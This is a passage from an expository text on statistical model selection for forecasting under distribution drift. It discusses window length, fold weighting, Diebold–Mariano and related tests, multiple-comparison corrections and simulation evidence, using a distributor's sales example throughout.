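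Some measures exaggerate such changes. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged cases that are positive. Prati and de Faria cut the share of positives in a simulated stream from 50% to 5% without changing the classifier. F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.36, while recall and the equivalent rate for negatives changed by less than 0.01.

Rare events may be missing from the window altogether. If an event has probability p each week, independently of other weeks, a window of W weeks contains none with probability

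(1 − p)^W

An unusually large order that arrives in 5% of weeks is missing from 51% of 13-week windows. The distributor would need a 59-week window to bring that share below 5%. Events that come in bursts are missing more often than the formula predicts. In Prati and de Faria's simulation of bursts, two classes each made up about 8% of cases. The formula gives less than a 1% chance that a window of 60 cases contains none, but in the simulation the figure was about 58%.

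The validation horizon may differ from the one that matters. The error over weeks 196 to 208 averages horizons of one to 13 weeks, but a distributor whose supplier takes ten weeks to deliver cares mainly about the longest ones. *Which Past Matters?* (2026) compares neural networks trained on different stretches of stock-market history, at eight horizons from five minutes to two hours. Five different choices of history each came first at one or more horizons. These leaders were identified from the test results, so some of the switching may be luck. *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026) reports a related problem in air-pollution forecasts for Elche, Spain. Models that stayed useful equally far ahead differed substantially at intermediate horizons in how well they performed relative to persistence.

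Choosing a model separately for each horizon would solve this but leave less data for each choice. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022) tested a similar approach for combinations of models, using separate weights at each horizon. Forecasts one and two weeks ahead improved slightly, while forecasts three and four weeks ahead became slightly worse. The longer-horizon forecasts probably worsened because their weights no longer drew on data from the shorter horizons. Using more weeks of data to set the weights reduced the decline in accuracy, which fits this explanation.

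Finally, a holdout keeps the newest data out of training. Refitting the chosen model on all 208 weeks fixes this, but a neural network that needs the held-out window for early stopping may be deployed without a refit. In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, Cai and Ye (2025) found that closing the gap between training and deployment improved three such models by 1.62% on average.

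### Drift bias and sampling noise

A longer window covers more seasons, more rare events and a more typical mix of cases, and it reduces the effect of chance. But it also gives more weight to conditions that no longer hold. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) bounds the sum of the two effects.

They divide the record into periods and let the process that generates the data change by any amount from one period to the next. Write μ(t) for a model's expected loss in the current period t. The forecaster estimates it by the model's average loss over the latest k periods. With probability at least 1 − δ,

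|average over k periods − μ(t)| ≤ φ(k) + ψ(k)

The first term is the drift bias:

φ(k) = the largest |μ(j) − μ(t)| among the latest k periods

It is zero when k is 1, and it can only stay the same or grow as the window reaches further back. The second term is the sampling noise. For a window with n observations (at least two),

ψ(k) = σ√(2 log(2/δ)/n) + 2M log(2/δ)/(3n)

where σ² is the average variance of the losses and M is the width of the range in which they must lie. The first part usually dominates, so the noise shrinks roughly like 1/√n.

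This bound concerns the error of one model. To rank two models, Han and colleagues apply it to the gap between them, which is the learned model's loss minus the baseline's. They show that

selection regret ≤ |estimated gap − true gap|

If the forecaster picks the better model, the regret is zero and the inequality holds trivially. If the forecaster picks the worse model, the estimated gap has the wrong sign, so it differs from the true gap by at least the size of the true gap, which is the regret.

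Drift therefore matters for ranking only when it changes the gap between the two models' errors. Suppose sales become steadily more erratic and both models' errors rise by 0.1 each quarter. Errors measured two years ago are now too low by 0.8 for both models, but the gap hasn't changed, so the old quarters are still good evidence about which model is better. The best window for ranking two models can be much longer than the best window for estimating either one's error.

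Working with the gap also reduces noise because, as Wager explained, the noise common to both models cancels. Han and colleagues prove a sharper result for squared error when the relation between inputs and outcomes drifts but the distribution of inputs stays the same. If one candidate is close to the ideal predictor, the regret shrinks much faster than 1/√n. They note that comparing separate estimates of each model's loss cannot achieve this.

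### How fast drift shortens the best window

A simple case shows how the two terms combine. Suppose each period has one observation and the gap moves by at most Δ from one period to the next. The drift bias of a k-period window is then at most (k − 1)Δ. If we ignore constants, the quantity to minimise is

(k − 1)Δ + 1/√k

Setting the derivative to zero gives k = (2Δ)^(−2/3). For Δ = 0.01 this is about 14 periods, with a drift bias of 0.13 and noise of 0.27. For Δ = 0.1 it is about 3 periods, with a bias of 0.20 and noise of 0.58. A tenfold increase in drift shortens the best window by a factor of 4.6.

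The latest period alone has no drift bias but a noise of 1, so its total is 1 in both cases, against 0.40 for the best window under slow drift and 0.78 under fast drift. For the latest period to have the lowest total, Δ must exceed about 0.29, which means the gap between the models must be able to move by more than 29% of the noise in a single period's score, every period and always in the same direction. This condition is demanding because real drift often reverses, which makes the bias of a longer window smaller than the formula assumes.

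More data per period shortens the best window, because there is less noise to average out. With 100 independent observations in each period and Δ still at 0.01, the noise term becomes 1/√(100k) and the best window falls from 14 periods to 3. A retailer that scores its models on thousands of products might therefore rely on the latest quarter, even though a distributor with one series shouldn't.

Han and colleagues estimate the gap in the current period, but a forecaster wants the gap in the next one. If drift is bounded, this mismatch adds at most Δ to the error for any window length, so the best length stays the same.

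Their theory also assumes that the same fitted models are scored on every past period. In a rolling-origin evaluation, however, the forecaster refits the learned model at each origin. Its older scores come from versions trained on less data, so the gap in scores can drift even when the data-generating process is stable.

### An adaptive window

In practice nobody knows Δ. Han and colleagues' algorithm estimates the drift from the data by comparing each window with all the shorter ones inside it:

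1. For every window length k, compute the average gap between the two models over the latest k periods.
2. Compute a noise allowance for each average. This is ψ(k) with the variance estimated from the data and the second part, which contains M, about four times as large.
3. Compare window k with each shorter window i. Take the distance between their average gaps and subtract both noise allowances. If the result is negative, count it as zero.
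4. Take the largest result over all the shorter windows as the drift estimate for window k.
5. Choose the window with the smallest sum of drift estimate and noise allowance.
6. Pick the learned model if the average gap in that window is zero or negative, and the baseline otherwise.

Step 3 is the most important step. Two averages over different windows will always differ a little by chance, so this step subtracts both allowances and leaves only the part of the difference that is too large to be easily explained by chance.

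For example, the distributor's gaps over the five quarters, from latest to earliest, are −2, 1, 2, 1 and 2. Suppose the noise allowance for k quarters is 1/√k.

| Latest k quarters | Average gap | Noise allowance | Drift estimate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | −0.50 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 1.35 | 1.80 |

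The three-quarter average differs from the latest quarter by 2.33. Chance can account for 1.58 of that, leaving 0.76 as estimated drift. The algorithm chooses two quarters, and the learned model wins with an average gap of −0.5.

The result depends heavily on the noise. If the allowance for one quarter is 2 instead of 1, no difference between windows exceeds what chance allows, so every drift estimate is zero. The algorithm then uses all five quarters and picks the baseline. With an allowance of 0.5, it uses only the latest quarter and picks the learned model.

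In their experiments, Han and colleagues set δ to 0.1 and dropped the part of the allowance that contains M. With those settings, an allowance of 2 for a 13-week quarter corresponds to weekly gaps with a standard deviation of about 3. That much variation would be unremarkable when the errors themselves are around 10, so the distributor's apparent change in quarter 5 is probably too weak to justify ignoring the earlier quarters. The algorithm could still be wrong, because when data are scarce it cannot detect any real drift and so pools old and new periods.

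With high probability, the algorithm's regret is guaranteed to be no more than a modest multiple of the smallest sum of drift bias and noise for any window. The multiple includes a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of periods. For example, if conditions have been stable for the last K periods and were very different before, the algorithm does nearly as well as a forecaster who knew K. For more than two candidates, Han and colleagues run a knockout tournament in which the winner of each pairwise comparison advances.

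Li, Lyu and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting*, apply a similar idea to choosing data for estimating financial risk. They fit the risk estimate on a long window and test it on every shorter window inside it. The long window passes if its estimate does nearly as well on each shorter window as an estimate fitted to that window alone. To set the allowed gap, they resample the shorter window many times, refit the estimate each time and record the extra loss caused by this random variation. The allowed gap is a high percentile of those losses, such as the 90th. They use the longest window that passes every test.

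### Weighting the windows

A forecaster can also keep every window in a rolling-origin evaluation and give the recent ones more weight. Baranovski (2026) analyses this option in *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift*. Sliding the training window forward through the record gives K folds. Each candidate's final score is the weighted sum of its fold scores, with weights w(1) to w(K) that sum to 1. Equal weights give an ordinary rolling-origin evaluation, and putting all the weight on fold K gives the last-window holdout.

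Unlike Han and colleagues, Baranovski refits the models in every fold and looks ahead to a deployment date after the end of the record. The bound on the selection regret has the form

Σ w(k) × [drift(k) + fitting error(k)] + noise × √(Σ w(k)²)

The drift term for a fold adds up four distances between distributions:

- from the fold's validation data to the recent data on which the chosen model will finally train
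- from the fold's training data to the deployment period
- from the fold's training data to its own validation data
- from the recent training data to the deployment period

Only the first two grow with the fold's age, so moving weight towards recent folds shrinks the drift part of the bound.

The last term, by contrast, is smallest with equal weights, when √(Σ w(k)²) takes its lowest possible value, 1/√K. The last-window holdout puts all the weight on the last fold, which raises this value to 1 and makes the noise term √K times as large. That is 2.2 times as large for the distributor's five quarters, and it would be 5 times with 25 folds. The noise shrinks as the number of observations in each validation block grows, but the drift does not. This agrees with the earlier calculation that plentiful data in each period favour recent windows.

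Intermediate weights add much less noise. If the distributor halves the weight with each quarter back in time, the latest quarter counts for 16/31 of the score and the oldest for 1/31, and the noise term is only 1.3 times its value under equal weights. The weighted gap is −0.39, so the learned model still wins. It wins as long as each quarter's weight is less than about 63% of the next quarter's, and the baseline wins if the weights are flatter than that.

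Equal weights have a different weakness on long records. Baranovski caps each fold's drift and fitting error at M, the largest possible loss, because the regret can never exceed M. If drift accumulates, nearly all the folds in a long enough record are old enough to reach the cap, and the bound under equal weights is uninformative however much data there is. Decaying weights avoid this, as does a cutoff that drops the oldest folds.

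Finding the weights that minimise the bound is a convex problem that a computer can solve easily, but it requires the speed of drift, which is unknown. The bound is also very loose. In Baranovski's two applications, the noise terms alone were about 200 times the actual regret. The forecaster can therefore use the bound to decide which way to move the weights, but not to set their values. The forecaster must also fix the weights before seeing the data, because picking the decay rate that gives the most appealing winner would be another way of tuning on the validation window.

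Another limitation is that Baranovski measures regret as if each candidate had been trained on unlimited data from the recent periods. This matters especially when one candidate is a baseline. Limited data makes a learned model worse than its ideal version, but it doesn't affect persistence, which has nothing to fit. A method could therefore have low regret in Baranovski's sense and still choose a learned model too complex for the data available.

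In *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025) study a related problem, how best to weight past data when training a model. They assume that the distribution changes through many small random shifts. If sampling noise is much larger than these shifts, pooling all the data is best. If the shifts are much larger than the noise, the best weights depend on how the shifts persist. When each shift depends only on the previous one, the best scheme gives a fraction of the weight to the latest period and spreads the rest evenly over all periods. The latest period gets nearly all the weight only when shifts persist almost completely. A slightly richer pattern of persistence leads to exponentially decaying weights. These results do not carry over directly to validation scores, but they suggest that using the latest data alone is an extreme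 choice for validation too.

### Where the assumptions fail

Both bounds assume that losses lie within a fixed range. Sales have no strict upper limit, so one enormous order could cause an error of any size. This is the least serious of the assumptions. Han and colleagues explain that very large losses only need to be sufficiently rare, though this adds another logarithmic factor.

A bigger problem is that both bounds treat the observations as independent. Forecast errors in neighbouring weeks tend to be alike, especially when all 13 forecasts start from the same origin. If the weekly gaps have a correlation of 0.5 from one week to the next, fading geometrically after that, 13 weeks carry about as much information as four or five independent ones. The noise is then larger than in the formulas, and a forecaster who ignores this will mistake luck for drift and choose too short a window. Baranovski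 expects the drift terms to still hold when observations are dependent, but says the noise part of the proof needs to be reworked. Li and colleagues offer a version of their method for dependent data, which resamples blocks of neighbouring observations to preserve their correlation.

The case for favouring recent windows also depends on how drift behaves over time. Baranovski assumes that the distance between the distributions at times t and t′ is at most

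L|t − t′|^α

where L sets the speed of drift and α is a number between 0 and 1. This limit grows with the time elapsed, so the bound treats an old fold as a poor guide to the future. With recurring seasons, the limit may still hold, but the actual distance rises and falls. The process that generates sales next spring may be closer to last spring's than to this winter's.

If the seasons are four equally spaced points on a circle of radius 1, neighbouring seasons are 1.4 apart, opposite seasons are 2 apart, and the same season a year earlier is at distance zero. The distributor is about to forecast quarter 6, which falls in the same season as quarter 2. If season were the only thing that changed, quarter 2 would be the best guide, and the baseline had the lower error that quarter, 10 against 11. But decaying weights would give quarter 2 little influence, and a last-window holdout would give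 it none.

Han and colleagues' algorithm can't solve this problem either, because its windows always run unbroken up to the latest period. A window that includes last spring must also include the summer, autumn and winter. If the gap between the models depends strongly on the season, the algorithm will detect a change at the start of winter and shorten the window to winter alone, just before the distributor needs a forecast for spring. Han and colleagues leave seasonal patterns to future work.

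Baranovski extends the bounds to recurring drift by replacing elapsed time with distance along a path such as this circle. An old fold from the right season can then have a small drift term, but the forecaster has to know or estimate the path. The bound also still compares the fold's validation data with the recent data on which the chosen model will train, so matching the season is not enough. Even where seasons clearly matter, one model's lead over another may not recur with them. On US flight delays, Baranovski found that weighting folds by calendar month did no better than weighting them equally.

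## Statistical tests: whether a lead in one window is real

Theoretical bounds on selection regret are usually too loose to show whether a particular lead is luck. Economists instead use tests that estimate the noise from the forecast errors. Many of these tests come from research on whether an economic variable has any predictive value. The distributor is asking a slightly different question, which affects which test is appropriate.

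### The Diebold–Mariano test

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano's test, published in 1995, compares two sets of forecasts for the same dates. For each date t, the analyst computes the loss difference

d(t) = baseline's loss − learned model's loss

so a positive value means that the learned model did better. The test statistic is the average difference d̄ divided by its standard error:

DM = d̄ / √(V/n)

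where n is the number of dates. If the differences were independent, V would simply be their variance. Errors on neighbouring dates tend to be alike, so V also includes the covariances γ(k) between differences k dates apart:

V = γ(0) + 2γ(1) + 2γ(2) + …

The analyst has to truncate this sum because a short record gives poor estimates of the later terms. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that for forecasts several steps ahead, the estimate of V is often negative in small samples, which leaves the statistic undefined. One remedy is to multiply γ(k) by 1 − k/q, so the weights fall steadily to zero at lag q.

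If the models are equally accurate and n is large, DM roughly follows a standard normal distribution and exceeds 1.645 about 5% of the time. The distributor's five quarterly differences are −2, −1, −2, −1 and 2. Their mean is −0.8, with a standard error of 0.73 if they are independent, so the statistic is −1.1. The baseline's lead over the five quarters could easily be luck. The latest quarter is even less informative, because its 13 weekly differences come from a single forecast origin.

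### How often a short window picks the wrong model

Suppose the learned model's true advantage over the baseline is 0.5 a month, the monthly differences in error have a standard deviation of 2, and the forecaster has 12 of them. If the differences are independent, their average has a standard error of 2/√12, or 0.58, so the true advantage is only 0.87 standard errors above zero. If the average is also normally distributed, it falls below zero about 19% of the time. In those cases the baseline has the lower validation error and the forecaster picks the wrong model.

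If neighbouring differences have a correlation of 0.5, fading geometrically at longer gaps, the standard error rises to 0.94 and the chance of a wrong choice to about 30%. The same calculation for longer records gives:

| Months of data | Wrong choice, independent differences | Wrong choice, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 19% | 30% |
| 24 | 11% | 23% |
| 60 | 3% | 13% |
| 120 | 0.3% | 6% |

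If the differences are correlated, a comparison using ten years of data still gives the wrong answer 6% of the time, even assuming the true advantage stays at 0.5 throughout.

The better model often has the lower error without leading by enough to be statistically significant. With 12 independent differences, a one-sided test at the 5% level requires an observed lead of at least 0.95. A model with a true advantage of 0.5 has the lower error 81% of the time but reaches that threshold only 22% of the time. A lead that isn't significant is therefore weak evidence that the models are equally good.

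### When the learned model contains the baseline

Many learned models contain the baseline as a special case. A regression that predicts sales from last week's sales, price and temperature turns into persistence if the coefficient on last week's sales is 1 and the others are zero. Economists call such models nested.

Suppose price and temperature are in fact useless. With the true coefficients, the two models would make identical forecasts, so they are equally accurate "in population". But the forecaster has to estimate the coefficients, and the estimates will not be exactly zero. Write u for the baseline's error and f for the difference between the two forecasts. The learned model's error is then u − f, and the difference in squared error is

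u² − (u − f)² = 2uf − f²

The first term averages zero because the forecasts depend only on data from before the shock u. The second term is never positive. The larger model therefore scores worse on average, even though the two are equally accurate in population. Todd Clark and Kenneth West's test corrects for this by adding the average of f² back to the learned model's score. Clark and Michael McCracken had earlier worked out the non-normal distributions that the usual statistics follow in this case.

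Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, derived a simpler form of that distribution. It applies to linear models that the forecaster re-estimates at every date and scores by squared error. Let ρ be the share of the record that comes before the first scored forecast. For a model with two useless parameters and errors of constant variance, their result implies that the larger model beats the baseline with probability

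½ × ρ^(1/√(1−ρ))

The chance of choosing a model with a useless input is 19% if the forecaster scores the last half of the record, 36% for the last tenth, and 39% for the last 13 of 208 weeks. On a short final window, the estimation error from a useless input has little effect on which model scores better, so the choice is not far from a coin toss.

A forecaster who has to deploy one of the models should not add f² back, because the deployed model will also have estimated coefficients. This is the reasoning behind Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White's test, which compares methods as fitted, including their estimation error. *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models* (Costantini and Kunst, 2018) gives the example of using an interest rate to forecast investment. If the rate has a very small real effect, the model that includes it would be better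 if the true coefficients were known. But with a limited record, the forecaster may do better to leave the rate out, because the error in estimating its effect can outweigh the benefit of including it. Giacomini and White fit the models on sliding windows of fixed length, so estimation error does not fade as the record grows.

One version of their test addresses whether a recent lead will last. As Costantini and Kunst describe it, the analyst checks the average loss difference and the average product of each loss difference and the one before it. The second average is positive if a model that leads in one month tends to lead in the next. Leads can persist in this way even when two models are equally good overall, and the latest result would then help in choosing between them.

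It is not always obvious whether two models are nested or partly overlap, especially if one is a flexible learned model. In *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024) add a random perturbation to both the numerator and denominator of the Diebold–Mariano statistic, so that the test can be used without finding this out first.

### Choosing the split after seeing the results

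All these tests assume that the forecaster decided where to cut the record before looking at the results. Hansen and Timmermann calculated what happens if a researcher tries every cut between 10% and 90% of the record and reports the most favourable one. A test at the 5% level then finds a significant advantage 15% of the time with one useless extra parameter, and nearly 22% of the time with five. This can also happen unintentionally, when researchers across a field try many cuts and remember the ones that worked.

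False positives are most likely at late cuts, which leave a short validation period. Searching only the cuts between 80% and 90% of the record raises the false-positive rate above 10%. To correct for this, Hansen and Timmermann take the smallest p-value over all the cuts and compare it with a stricter threshold. For a model with one extra parameter, that p-value must be below 1.3% to be significant at the 5% level.

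They applied this to monthly US stock returns from 1926 to 2010. The learned model was a regression on the default spread, the difference in yield between lower-rated and top-rated corporate bonds, and the baseline was the historical mean. The regression looked significantly better only if the validation period began between the early 1950s and the early 1970s. Its smallest p-value was 3.4%, which rose to above 10% after the adjustment. A second regression, on dividend yield, had a smallest p-value below 0.1% and remained significant after the adjustment.

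Researchers are similarly free to choose the length of the training window. *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* (Rossi and Inoue, 2012) lists studies of monthly exchange rates that used windows of 93, 120 and 216 observations. Researchers who try several lengths may report one that did well by luck, but if they try only one, they may miss a real advantage that appears at other lengths. Rossi and Inoue compute the test for every length in a range, such as 15% to 85% of the record. They then compare either the largest statistic or the average with critical values that account for testing many lengths.

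### Following relative accuracy over time

An average over the whole validation period can hide a change in which model is better. If the learned model is better by 1 for three years and worse by 1 for the next three, the average difference is zero, and a test on the average will probably not detect either lead.

Giacomini and Rossi's fluctuation test follows the difference in accuracy over time. The analyst computes a Diebold–Mariano statistic for every window of m consecutive dates in the record and takes the largest value (Rossi 2021, *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*). The critical value is higher than for a single test, because the largest of many statistics tends to be high by chance. Rossi's example compares a random walk with a model that forecasts the dollar–pound exchange rate from differences in interest rates. Over the whole period since 1973, their average squared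 errors were almost the same, 0.0245 and 0.0249, and the difference was not significant in ordinary tests. In the fluctuation test, the interest-rate model was better in the mid-1980s but not afterwards.

Such changes can occur even when the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. Rossi shows that a model with a useful input x has a squared error about β²σ² lower than a model without it, where β is the effect of x and σ² is its variance. If the distributor's prices stop varying, a learned model that uses price loses its advantage, even though customers respond to prices as before. Rossi therefore recommends testing directly for changes in relative accuracy rather than for changes in a model's parameters.

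The fluctuation test is better at describing the past than at choosing the next model. Rossi and Sekhposyan (*Has models' forecasting performance for US output growth and inflation changed over time, and when?*, 2008) found such reversals in US data using 120-month windows centred on each date. Their latest estimate therefore describes a date five years before the end of the record. A shorter window would be more current but noisier. Even if the test finds that the leader has changed before, the forecaster still doesn't know whether it will change again next quarter.

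### Whether holdout tests waste data

Some econometricians think that a holdout is the wrong tool for testing whether an input has predictive value. In economics, a predictor is often significant when researchers fit a model to the full record but not when they test it on held-out data, and they usually conclude that the full-sample result was spurious. *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability* (Inoue and Kilian, 2002) instead attributes the difference to the holdout test's lower power. Because the test scores only part of the record, it is more likely to miss a real effect.

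They compared a constant with a regression on one predictor, and the holdout tests scored forecasts on between 30% and 70% of the record. With correct critical values, the holdout and full-sample tests had the same rate of false positives, but the full-sample tests had more power in every case they simulated. They also considered a researcher who had searched over two predictors, and adjusted the critical values for that search. The full-sample test then always had more power if theory predicted the direction of the effect. Without such a prediction, neither test consistently had more power when the holdout test re-estimated the model at each date.

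Inoue and Kilian also argue that a holdout does not protect against a search for good results, because a researcher who sees one predictor fail on the held-out data can try another.

Later work explains the loss of power more precisely. In *Equivalence between out-of-sample forecast comparisons and Wald statistics* (2015), Hansen and Timmermann showed that common holdout statistics are equivalent, in large samples, to combinations of the ordinary statistics for testing a coefficient. Diebold concludes that in the settings they study, a holdout comparison loses a lot of power and has no extra benefit. In Hansen and Timmermann's 2012 analysis of sample splits, a key part of the test's signal, relative to its noise, is proportional to √(1−ρ), where 1−ρ is the share of the record that is scored. It is 71% of its maximum if the researcher scores half the record and 25% for the distributor's 13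 weeks out of 208.

In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (2015), Diebold also complains that researchers use the Diebold-Mariano test to compare models. He writes that he and Mariano meant it for comparing forecasts, and that full-sample methods are simpler and more compelling for comparing models. Diebold (2017) credits Keisuke Hirano and Jonathan Wright with identifying why holdouts are inefficient for choosing models, and with showing that bagging can greatly reduce this inefficiency. In bagging, the forecaster repeats the selection and fitting on many resampled versions of the data and averages the resulting forecasts.

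Inoue and Kilian's argument is convincing on whether a predictive relation exists in the population. They say that choosing the better forecasting model is a different problem, because a model that leaves out a real effect may forecast better. Their full-sample tests also need a linear regression with a small, known set of candidate inputs. No comparable test exists for a large neural network that can fit its training data almost perfectly.

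Drift is another reason to hold out recent data. Inoue and Kilian point out that with enough data, a full-sample test will detect a predictor that worked during only part of the record, while a holdout test may miss it. They count this in favour of the full-sample test, but it could be a drawback for the distributor, because the relation the test detects may have ended years ago.

### The best of many candidates

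A forecaster who compares dozens of learned models will usually find one that looks good. Suppose 50 models are all exactly as accurate as the baseline, and the noise in their scores is independent. The model with the best score will, on average, look about 2.25 standard errors better than it is, which is an apparent advantage of 1.3 in the 12-month example. There is a 92% chance that at least one of the 50 will pass a 5% test against the baseline.

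Real candidates usually make similar errors, and all are compared with the same baseline, so the noise in their differences from the baseline is seldom independent. If every pair of these differences has a correlation of 0.8, the best of 50 candidates looks only about 1.0 standard errors better than the average candidate.

When 50 models are equally good, picking one by luck does harm only if the baseline is better than all of them. If each of the 50 is worse than the baseline by 0.5 and their noise is independent, the best-scoring one will still appear better than the baseline by about 0.8 on average. A last-window holdout will then almost certainly replace the baseline with a worse model.

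White's reality check, published in 2000, tests whether the best candidate's lead is larger than a search of this size would produce by chance:

1. Compute each candidate's average advantage over the baseline and note the largest.
2. Draw a new record by resampling blocks of neighbouring dates, using the same dates for every candidate.
3. Compute each candidate's average advantage in the new record and subtract its average from step 1. This removes any real advantage and leaves only noise.
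4. Note the largest result, and repeat steps 2 to 4 many times.
5. The p-value is the share of these repetitions in which the largest result exceeds the largest advantage from step 1.

The procedure uses the same dates for every candidate, so it accounts for the correlation between them. With 50 independent candidates, the winner would need a lead of about 3.1 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 1.645 for a single candidate. The forecaster has to include every model they tried, because leaving out the failures makes the search look smaller than it was. Inoue and Kilian add that White's theory assumes that the underlying averages are normally distributed, so it does not cover the nested comparisons they study.

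Finance researchers also use the probability of backtest overfitting, a measure that David Bailey, Marcos López de Prado and colleagues devised for trading strategies. A backtest is a trial of a strategy on past data. The analyst cuts the record into an even number of blocks and considers every way of choosing half of them. With 16 blocks there are 12,870 ways. For each one, the analyst finds the strategy that did best in the chosen blocks and its rank in the remaining blocks. The measure is the share of choices for which that strategy ranks below the median in the remaining blocks.

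If all the strategies are equally good, the measure's expected value is about 50%, because winning in one half gives no information about rank in the other. A low value means that the winner in one half usually ranks above the median in the other. The measure is closer than a p-value to what the forecaster wants to know, but it ignores time order. In many of the divisions, the "first half" includes later dates than the second, so the measure can be low even if the ranking changed recently.

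### Keeping the baseline unless the learned model wins by a margin

A simple safeguard is to deploy the learned model only if its lead exceeds a margin set in advance. The margin might be a fixed percentage of the baseline's error or a number of standard errors. A fixed percentage doesn't adjust for the amount of data. If the baseline's error is 10, a 5% margin is 0.5, which is less than one standard error in the 12-month example. A learned model no better than the baseline would exceed that margin 19% of the time if the differences are independent and 30% if they are correlated.

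The plainest argument for a margin is that a tiny improvement isn't worth a learned model's extra cost. There is also a statistical argument, which depends on what the forecaster believed before the comparison. Suppose learned models of this kind have had an average advantage of μ in the past, with a standard deviation of τ between cases, and that the standard error of the current comparison is s. If both distributions are normal, the best estimate of the true advantage is

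(τ²d̄ + s²μ) / (τ² + s²)

Leaving costs aside, the learned model is the better choice if this is positive, which requires

d̄ > −μs²/τ²

If μ is zero, the margin is zero however noisy the comparison is. Noise alone does not justify favouring the baseline, because it is as likely to hide a real advantage as to create a false one. If such models are usually worse than the baseline, the margin should grow with the noise. For μ = −0.3 and τ = 0.5, the margin is 0.4 with 12 independent monthly differences and about 1.1 with correlated ones.

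Requiring statistical significance before choosing the learned model sets an especially strict margin, which is 0.95 in the 12-month example with independent differences. If the learned model is truly worse by 0.5, this margin reduces the average selection regret from 0.10 to almost zero. If it is truly better by 0.5, the margin raises the average regret from 0.10 to 0.39, because the forecaster keeps the baseline 78% of the time. If these are the only two possibilities, the margin is worthwhile only when the learned model has less than about a 24% chance of being better.

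Costantini and Kunst tested the significance rule in simulations. They scored two time-series models on the second half of a series and picked one to forecast the next value. One rule picked the model with the lower squared error. The others kept the simpler model unless the more complex one had the lower error and a test also favored it at the 5% level.

In the first experiment, the simpler model predicted from the latest value alone, while the more complex one also used its own latest error. With series of 50 values, choosing between them by a Diebold–Mariano test with critical values corrected for nesting gave better forecasts than the plain comparison when the simpler model was true or nearly true, and worse forecasts when the extra term had a strong effect. With 100 values, the plain comparison was better in most cases. Rules based on Giacomini and White's test, or on the uncorrected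 Diebold–Mariano test, did considerably worse because they almost always kept the simpler model.

A stricter rule worked better where the simpler model was a good choice anyway. In a simulation based on UK inflation, with 100 values, the squared error was 0.183 for the plain comparison and 0.175 with Giacomini and White's test, close to the 0.174 from always using the simpler model. In another, based on US output growth, the plain comparison chose the more complex model in 303 of 1,000 runs. Adding the uncorrected Diebold–Mariano test reduced that to 58, but the forecasts hardly improved. In the 245 runs where the two rules chose different models, the rule with the test had the smaller error in 123 and the plain comparison in 122.

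## Experiments in which the best model is known

A forecaster can only estimate which model will be better next quarter, and even after the quarter ends, the model with the smaller errors may just have been lucky. Some researchers therefore set up experiments in which they know which candidate is best in the next period, so they can run a selection procedure hundreds of times and measure its selection regret directly.

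Researchers can find out which model is best by simulating the data, since they can compute every candidate's true error from the process they wrote. They can also take a very large dataset and treat all the observations from a month or a year as the whole population. They then give the selection procedure only a small random sample from each period and use all the data to determine which candidate was best.

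Baranovski uses both designs to compare three ways of weighting the folds of a rolling-origin evaluation: equal weights, weights that decrease with a fold's age, and a last-window holdout. In every fold, the candidate models train on five consecutive periods and predict the next one.

### A gradual change in a simulation

In Baranovski's simulation, the outcome depends on four features whose importance shifts slowly. Feature 4 is the most useful in the latest 10 periods, feature 3 in the 20 before that, feature 2 in the 20 before those, and feature 1 in all earlier periods. Each candidate is a regression on one feature, so the right choice for the next period is always the regression on feature 4. Each period has only 10 observations.

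On a record of 10 periods, the last-window holdout had an average regret of 0.066 over 1,000 runs, compared with 0.023 for equal weights. This short record yields five folds, and feature 4 is best in all of them, so averaging the folds reduces noise with no drawback. Under the formulas that generated the data, picking feature 3 gives a regret of about 0.21, and picking feature 1 or 2 gives about 0.33. The last-window holdout must therefore have picked a wrong feature in roughly 20% to 31% of runs, and equal weights in 7% to 11%.

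A record of 160 periods gives 155 folds, and feature 1 is best in about 105 of them. Weighting the folds equally now leads to feature 1, the worst choice available. The older history doesn't affect the last-window holdout, so its regret stays about the same. Weights that fall by 20% to 30% with each period of age do best, with about a third of the last-window holdout's regret. When the weights fall by only 10% a period, the procedure picks feature 3 a third of the time, because the folds in which it was best still have too much weight.

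Kley, Preuß and Fryzlewicz (2016), in *Predictive, finite-sample model choice for time series under stationarity and non-stationarity*, simulated a choice closer to the distributor's. One candidate fits an autoregression to the whole history, as if its coefficients never changed. The other fits it to a recent stretch only. The procedure tunes both on one validation window, compares them on a second and deploys the winner in the window after that. In the main example, the coefficient on the latest value moves between 0.61 and 0.99, in two full cycles over the series. For one-step forecasts, the winner on the second validation window also won the next window in these shares of 10,000 runs:

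| Length of series | Observations per window | Same winner in the next window |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 53% |
| 500 | 49 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 88 | 64% |
| 2,000 | 159 | 81% |
| 10,000 | 627 | 99% |

With 12 or 49 observations in a window, the winner of the latest window barely helped predict the winner of the next. The last row shows 99% because the adaptive candidate won almost every window of that length, not because the procedure tracked a changing leader.

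With 100 observations, the fixed candidate had the lower average error, even though it makes a false assumption. The procedure picked it in 58% of runs. Across 15 simulated processes, Kley and colleagues found that the adaptive candidate was clearly better only if the series was long, the coefficients varied a lot or the process was close to a random walk.

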